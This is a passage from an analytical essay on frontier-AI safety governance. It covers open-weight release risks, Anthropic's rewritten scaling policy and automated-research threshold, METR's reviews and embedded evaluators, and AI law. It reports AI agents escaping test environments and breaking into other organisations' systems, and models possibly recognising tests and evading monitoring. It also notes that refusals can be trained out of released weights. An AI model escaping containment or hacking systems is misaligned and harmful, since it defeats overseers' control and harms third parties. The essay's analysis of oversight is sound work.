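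A licence can forbid dangerous uses, and a court might order a website to take down the model's files. Neither would stop someone who keeps a private copy and intends to break the law. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer also can't repair its safeguards. A person with the weights can run the model without any separate classifier and train it further to remove its refusals. The developer therefore has to judge before release how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately modified it.

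OpenAI tried to do this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. It had postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to Somatirtha, in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible:

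- For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and used reinforcement learning with web browsing.
- For cybersecurity, they trained the model as a coding agent on hacking challenges.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High level in both areas. It may have added slightly to the biological abilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

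This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses dangerous questions. But it shows only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve with their methods at the time. Someone may later find a better way to train or equip the model, and OpenAI won't be able to withdraw it by then.

In the earlier misuse example, an unprotected current model adds 0.2 successful attacks a year. If its developer discovers after 60 days that the safeguards have failed completely, and withdraws the model at once, the model will have added about 0.03 attacks. If the weights are public and people use them for five years, the model will have added one attack, about 30 times as many. The true difference may be smaller, because attackers would probably have had other models to use within five years. Still, the developer should keep a larger safety margin for an open-weight release than for a model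 it can withdraw.

Vetted access and withdrawal work only while the developer holds every copy of the model. Neither can stop someone who has stolen a copy from using it, just as neither can once the developer has published the model.

### If one company stops and the others continue

Most of these measures delay a developer's work, reduce its sales, or both. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic has also acknowledged competitive costs (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Investors did not seem worried, though. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay, although one day's share price is weak evidence about the cost.

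The usual argument against going further is that a less careful rival would take the lead. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would change who was ahead without giving society the time it needed to deliberate. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic believes a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

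The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* adds that companies would also need agreed thresholds for what counts as too fast, and a body with the authority to call a halt. None of these existed yet. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

A reader put rough numbers on the argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The reader supposed that AI development has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company moves quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. On those numbers, the careful company would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points if it stopped completely.

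But the same numbers can justify a short delay. Suppose six weeks of extra safety work raises the careful company's chance from 80% to 82%. The delay is then worthwhile if the risk of losing the lead because of it is below about 9%. According to Amodei, the gap between the leading American companies is rarely more than a few months, and Chinese models usually trail them by no more than 6–12 months. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12–23% of the lead over China.

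The result also depends on the careful company's chance of success being 20 points higher than its rivals'. Each company is likely to overestimate how careful it is, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. If the rival's chance of success is 75%, the same delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the lead is no more than about 29%. If the rival is just as careful, losing the lead does not reduce safety.

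This argument is also in some tension with Anthropic's own strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good safety practices to avoid losing staff and customers. Amodei calls these effects very strong. If that is right, rivals might copy a delay as well, and a company that stopped alone would lose less than it seems. But rivals may be less willing to copy a delay than other practices, because they could gain so much by continuing.

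Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

Some of Anthropic's critics reject the idea that its leadership makes the industry safer. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that some of them argue it has pushed its competitors closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. If they are right, slowing down would reduce the pressure Anthropic puts on everyone else.

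The argument that a developer will lose its lead to rivals applies most directly to a delay in training, which postpones the company's next advance. It is much weaker against vetted access and delayed releases, which mostly cost revenue, because the company can keep doing research with the model. So a developer can't reasonably use the fear of losing its lead to justify releasing a model with weak safeguards, unless it needs the revenue to keep competing.

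A company may also give up less by delaying than it suggests. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A reply said that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, and they could settle this by checking what its computers do between November and January.

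## Changing the requirement when it cannot be met

A developer whose mitigations fall short can also change the requirement. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to pause. Less than nine months later, it declared that it had met the policy's threshold for AI greatly speeding up AI research, the first serious test of the new rules.

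### The promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, if a model needed third-level protections that were not ready, Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as switching users to a weaker model. If it found none, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was weak security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable.

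The promise lasted until 2026, but Anthropic changed what it applied to several times. These are the main changes, most of them from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | General standards replace lists of safeguards. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggers stronger protections automatically. |
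| 2.1, March 2025 | The threshold for AI research becomes two thresholds. Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for each level before it builds models at the level below. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The third-level security standard excludes more kinds of insider. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Company plans and recommendations for the industry replace the promise to pause. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic redefines the automated-research threshold and adds that it may pause even when no commitment requires it. |
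| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic revises the automated-research threshold again. |

Some of these changes came from learning more about the risks. By 2024, for example, Anthropic had concluded that a model able to copy itself at the level the company first had in mind did not need third-level protections. It kept the ability as a checkpoint that leads to more testing. That conclusion may well have been correct, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a change the company made because a requirement had become inconvenient.

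### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic's general argument was that if one company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also gave more specific reasons in the post announcing version 3.0.

Anthropic had hoped that clear thresholds would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial finished.

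This explains why the thresholds did little to persuade anyone else, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the promise. Anthropic had already found a way to deal with the uncertainty when it gave Claude Opus 4 the stronger protections without settling whether the model needed them, and Anthropic says the cost was reasonable.

Governments also disappointed Anthropic. The company counts it as a success that California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but it judged that US federal politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that Anthropic was right.

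#### The RAND report

The last reason was security. Anthropic quoted a RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), to show that the higher levels of Anthropic's old policy might be impossible for one company to meet. According to Anthropic, the report calls RAND's security level 5 "currently not possible" and says it will probably require help from the national security community.

The quotation is good support for a claim about level 5, but it does not show that level 4 is out of reach. Level 5 is RAND's highest, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers, and a private company can hardly be expected to manage that alone. For automated research, though, Anthropic itself recommends security "roughly in line with" level 4, which is meant to stop those hackers' more routine operations. RAND also wrote "currently" in 2024, almost two years before the rewrite.

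Anthropic had never finished defining its fourth and fifth safety levels, so it could have required level 4 security for them and kept the promise to pause. It says it considered making the higher levels easy to meet and decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. But level 4 security would not have been easy to meet, and Anthropic considers it roughly right for the whole industry.

### The dispute over the broken promise

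The strongest criticism is that people relied on the promise when making decisions they cannot now undo. Someone may have joined Anthropic because of it, and a legislator may have seen less need for a law because a leading company had already bound itself.

Dropping the promise also weakens other promises of the same kind, because they make staff prepare early only if staff believe the company will keep them even at a large loss. Suppose a company can prepare the required safeguards in advance for $1 billion, and would lose $3 billion in delayed sales if it had to wait for them. If managers are certain that the company will keep its promise, they should spend the $1 billion. If they think there is only a 30% chance, the expected loss from being unprepared is $0.9 billion, which is less than the safeguards cost.

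Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky expected some people to be upset about moving away from "hard commitments", but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to its commitments.

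That impression was easy to get. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause, and calls the rewrite the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic's warning that it might loosen its restrictions had also changed over time. In 2023, Anthropic wrote of doing so in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A later version added the broader exception for an ordinary competitor without equivalent safeguards.

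That exception makes the rewrite harder to justify. It already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a careless rival pulled ahead, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Dropping the promise altogether also removed the constraint when no careless rival was ahead.

To its credit, Anthropic changed the rule openly and before reaching the higher levels. A company that formally kept the promise but interpreted every threshold in its own favour would have been harder to criticise and no safer. The timing is still awkward, because Anthropic declared one of those higher thresholds met later that year.

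The dispute became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement that day calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to stop promising unilateral pauses.

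The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports similar criticism from the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark. So many signatures are good evidence that Anthropic has lost trust, but they don't help much in judging how far the old promise would have reduced the risk.

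### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced its promise with three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. In these commitments, "highly capable" describes a model that crosses the automated-research threshold.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it will then do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and no competitor will have one soon. | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed for as long as it has a significant lead. |
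| Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. |
| A competitor has a significantly better mitigation that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay. |

Under its commitments, Anthropic must delay if it is well ahead or if every relevant rival is careful. The commitments do not cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless.

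The second commitment is especially hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about all the competitors. If there are four and each has an 80% chance of being able to provide such evidence, the chance that all four do is only about 41%. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that is a statement of attitude, and nobody could show that the company had broken it.

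### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI has taken almost the opposite approach. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it keeps its requirements by default but allows itself to lower them if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first meet these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
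- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The two companies' rules differ most when the evidence about competitors is poor. OpenAI can't use its exception until it has confirmed what the rival did, so its normal requirements stay in force. Anthropic's duties to delay begin only once it has the evidence, so until then it doesn't have to delay. OpenAI's rule is clearly safer on this point, though the requirement it keeps in force is only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

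The condition about overall risk matters much more than the one about being more protective than the rival. Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that remove 95% of the uplift from a model, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards remove only 40%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 50% and still be more protective than the rival. This would do little harm if every attacker had already switched to the rival's model. But if some attackers know only OpenAI's products, or get further by using both models, lowering the requirement would increase the risk, and OpenAI should not do it.

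OpenAI also makes that judgement itself. Because it only has to do better than the rival in question, the least careful developer determines how low the requirement could go.

### How Anthropic defines the automated-research threshold

Of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the simpler is for models to be able to replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

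- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the normal rate. It has to compare the new rate both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from more staff or computation.
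- If the trend continues, it will probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computation grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these amount to a ninefold increase, so two such years amount to 81-fold. In general:

acceleration = log(this year's increase) ÷ log(normal yearly increase)

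This test is harder to meet than it sounds. If computation still grows threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year for the total increase to reach 81-fold, which is normally three years of algorithmic progress. If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would become nine times as efficient, the total increase would be 27-fold, and the acceleration would be 1.5. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

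In July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, a chip shortage might halve the rate of progress, and AI might double it back to normal. The company would then be below the threshold, even though it would depend on AI as much as in a year when AI doubled the normal rate.

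The reason for the change is sensible. Anthropic wants to detect the point at which AI progress starts to speed itself up, and that may never happen if other factors keep cancelling out the gains from AI. But a company could reach that point without realising how much of its research AI was doing, and then speed up suddenly once the chip shortage ended.

### What Anthropic declared in November 2026

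Anthropic made the declaration in documents for its share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the prospectus:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
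| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not by what it had observed from current ones. |

In the last version, Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Much of the public learned of it from the press, including a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

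On 9 November, one day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accused the company of gaslighting its readers in that part of the card. Zinner points out that the statement in the card and the declaration can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's expected progress. The definition does allow Anthropic to act on what it expects, but someone who read only the system card would have had a badly incomplete picture.

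Acting on expectations is a good idea in principle, because benchmark results come after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for them will recognise an acceleration late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

#### Whether it had crossed earlier

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version and a lot of other internal data, thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

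According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private report's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold yearly increase, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. "Less than a factor of two" was therefore accurate but misleading about how close the company was to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

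METR estimated that abilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused more than half of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). With that much uncertainty, nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read only the redacted version of the same report and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

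METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't settle this for themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

Models seem further from reaching the threshold by the other route. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

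### Which duties followed

The clearest new duty is outside review. When a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must give the full report to at least one independent reviewer. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. Anthropic had already voluntarily let METR review parts of the August report.

The wording leaves a gap, however. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold, but in November it concluded that the company had met the threshold and that Mythos 5.2 had not. On a strict reading, the duty may not begin until a Risk Report covers a stronger model. The same problem affects a rule that Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has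 already analysed. Anthropic could declare the threshold met without triggering that deadline, because it had not named a model.

Neither commitment to delay seems to have applied. The one for a company in the lead covers highly capable models that Anthropic expects to have imminently, but it also requires clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Amodei has put the gap between the leading American companies at a few months at most. The other commitment requires strong evidence that every rival has its risks under control. Anthropic could not easily have had that evidence, since OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments as recently as September.

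Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

### Whether the planned mitigations were ready

In its policy, Anthropic had listed what it would do about automated research without giving dates, although its Roadmap set a target of 1 January 2027 for the red-teaming goal. This is how far it had got, as far as the public evidence goes:

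| Planned measure | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complete ambitious research projects on security | Launched by April; no public sign that they were complete |
| Record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats | Unclear; the prospectus still warned that people might lose sight of some processes |
| Assess models' alignment systematically | In use; Anthropic relied on such an assessment in its August Risk Report |
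| Find jailbreaks better than the participants in its bug bounties | Reached on 6 October, for biological weapons classifiers |
| Report on all of this, with outside review | METR had reviewed parts of the August report; the next report was due by February 2027 |

Only the red-teaming goal was clearly complete. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set that goal in February with only "moderate confidence" that it could be met, so reaching it early was an achievement. But red-teaming protects against users who misuse the model. The threshold is mainly about AI progressing faster than anyone can control it, and the security projects and the records matter more for that danger.

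Amodei's reason for delaying the next training run was that alignment and security were not yet good enough for it, which also suggests that the company was not ready.

Under version 2.2, a similar threshold would have required Anthropic to provide fourth-level security or an equivalent, or else stop. Under version 3.4, it broke no rule by continuing, but it still delayed the training run, introduced a 14-day wait before using new models in its own research and, as Eadicicco reports, paused general releases. A return to the old promise might have produced much the same result for the next few months. But because Anthropic chose these measures itself, it can end them as soon as it decides that its protections are good enough or that a rival is too close.

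## Who decides, and who checks the decision

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the company that wants to use the model also employs the people who judge whether a mitigation is adequate. Outside evaluators have begun to check their reasoning. Some newer laws require companies to follow their own policies, but few authorities can reject a safeguard simply because it is too weak.

### Inside the companies

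At Anthropic, in-house specialists assess each risk and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak points in it, usually with help from a few trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for its models can go ahead.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance bodies. The February 2025 edition of its framework named three councils within Google that might make it.

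| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | In-house specialists | Technical staff | Staff who develop and test the safeguards |
| Who advises | Other employees and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and, where needed, outside ones |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
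| Who can overrule | The board, though it normally sees the report after approval | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee | Google has published little about this |

A chief executive who holds back a model gives up revenue and perhaps the company's lead. Under that pressure, even someone sincere about safety may interpret uncertain evidence in favor of release, and much of the evidence is uncertain. Since November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive has also had to answer to public shareholders.

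The Responsible Scaling Officer has a conflict of interest too. Under Anthropic's policy, the same person helps propose changes to the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and receives reports of violations.

The policy has several measures to limit these conflicts:

- Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and can choose an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.
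- At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report.
- Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.
- About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

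The yearly check covers only procedure, so Anthropic could pass it with a badly reasoned report as long as the right people had signed. Circulating the full report is probably more useful, because it is hard to mislead 200 well-informed colleagues. The Trust could be a stronger check, but thezvi noted that the Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August 2026 report.

Outside review also comes late. In the formal process, Anthropic sends a report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, normally after the chief executive has approved it. For now, this means that reviewers' criticism can seldom change the decision. The company says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust see the report.

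### METR's review of October 2026

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They called their review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the internal version of the August report, which includes material missing from the public version, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account of its tests and monitoring.

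Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR made minor changes but kept all its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They attributed that level mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training.

It makes sense to rely most on a model's limited ability, because a model that cannot hide a long and complicated plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even if it has bad goals and the monitoring is poor. Anthropic's argument also depends heavily on its models being bad at covert action. Evidence of good alignment is harder to trust because it comes largely from tests that a model may recognise as tests. The company's monitoring had also missed real break-ins for months.

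Jurkovic and colleagues called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public report would have been too reassured.

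The doubt about detection is the most serious of these criticisms. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods rate the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. After a "low" rating, the chance that the risk is high falls only to about 14%. If the methods rated a high risk "low" just 5% of the time, that chance would fall to about 1%.

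#### What this means for more capable models

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model. In a simple made-up example, a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic plan if it is misaligned, and a 50% chance of getting past the mitigations if it tries. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 2,000.

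If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to carry out such a plan, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 40. Bringing it back to 1 in 2,000 would require mitigations that fail only 1% of the time. A developer that has relied on its models being weak may therefore need to improve its safeguards greatly within one generation. It also has to notice the change early enough to respond, which is why METR's doubts about detection matter.

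The speed of releases makes outside checks harder. Anthropic published the system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, about seven weeks before METR published its review of the August report. To evaluate that model, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

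In its section on automated research, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The review was a useful warning, but it did not oblige Anthropic to withdraw the model or change the rating.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic aims to reduce the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what it knows itself. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

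According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. They have desks at the company, use its equipment and have access to its internal tools. But Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, warns that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

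Giving an evaluator internal access is clearly better than having them review a document, because the evaluator can look at monitoring records, question the engineers who maintain those records and find out what a Risk Report left out. Continuous access could also reveal a problem before a release, when the company can still act on it.

The first results show the limits of the arrangement. METR could freely publish the highest-level conclusions of its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's interpretation of it. That interpretation was uncertain, because much of the redacted evidence could reasonably be read in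 more than one way.

Less redaction than this is possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Evidence about research speed may be more sensitive, though.

#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

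Anthropic's policy for formal outside reviews bars reviewers and their managers from having a financial interest in the company, and from being related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. The policy does not mention friendships or past relationships, which are common in a field this small. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, though, so it had no fee to lose.

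The criticism that embedded evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors have a regulator with legal powers behind them. If METR concluded that a safeguard was inadequate, it could tell Anthropic and the public, but it could not stop a release. Embedded evaluators are still worth having, because a company would be embarrassed to ignore a public objection from people who have seen the evidence, although this pressure weakens as a delay becomes more expensive.

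### What the law adds

A government can check whether a company followed its own policy, or it can decide for itself whether the company's mitigations are good enough. American state laws mostly do the first, while the European Union can do both.

| Rules | What the developer has to do | Can an authority reject a mitigation as inadequate? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | No. The state can act if the company breaks its own framework or makes false claims |
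| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with some faster incident reporting | No, in the version due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes. The European Commission can demand stronger mitigations or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| US testing framework | Nothing compulsory; developers may give the government early access | Not formally, though officials have used other powers to the same effect |

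#### California and New York

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies ways to verify what the companies say. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws, and it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

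California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation. That could be enough to punish careless paperwork, but it is small compared with the income from a leading model.

A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework requires safeguards that remove 95% of the uplift from its model, and another's requires only "appropriate" safeguards. If both developers' safeguards remove 90%, the first developer has broken its framework and the second may well have kept to its own, although the public faces the same risk from both.

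Companies can also choose which promises to include in the framework the law covers. According to its policy, Anthropic deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI published a separate framework in May 2026. California can probably enforce each company's compliance document much more easily than its better-known voluntary policy.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An authority could have argued that weak safeguards made a release illegal, whatever the company's framework required. The state dropped that prohibition when it amended the law to resemble California's.

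#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about systemic risk, it can require the provider to add mitigations. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

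The Commission may find it hard to use these powers against a company that follows the EU's Code of Practice, which lets providers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET (2025) explains that regulators will presume a provider that follows the Code is complying with the Act. To reject a mitigation, the Commission would therefore probably have to show that the provider's justification was poor or that its tests had missed something. The Commission can do this because it receives the full reports, but the public is less able to find such flaws because the Code requires providers to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances.

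The first serious test may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

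Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the EU can reject the safeguards on a released model but has little power over an unreleased one inside the company, where several of the worst incidents of 2026 began. Their argument looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI also offers that model to customers.

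#### The US testing framework

The federal framework is voluntary, and the executive order behind it says it does not create a licensing requirement. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish the framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

Developers can hardly prepare mitigations to meet unpublished criteria, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them consistently. The government nonetheless used export controls to force the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare. Federal officials can therefore reject a safeguard in practice, but there is no public standard or clear procedure for appeal.

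### Public risk limits and a power to stop releases

On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* that the UK government, answerable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts and which safeguards it requires. The people who would suffer from a catastrophe can vote out a government but have no say in who runs an AI company.

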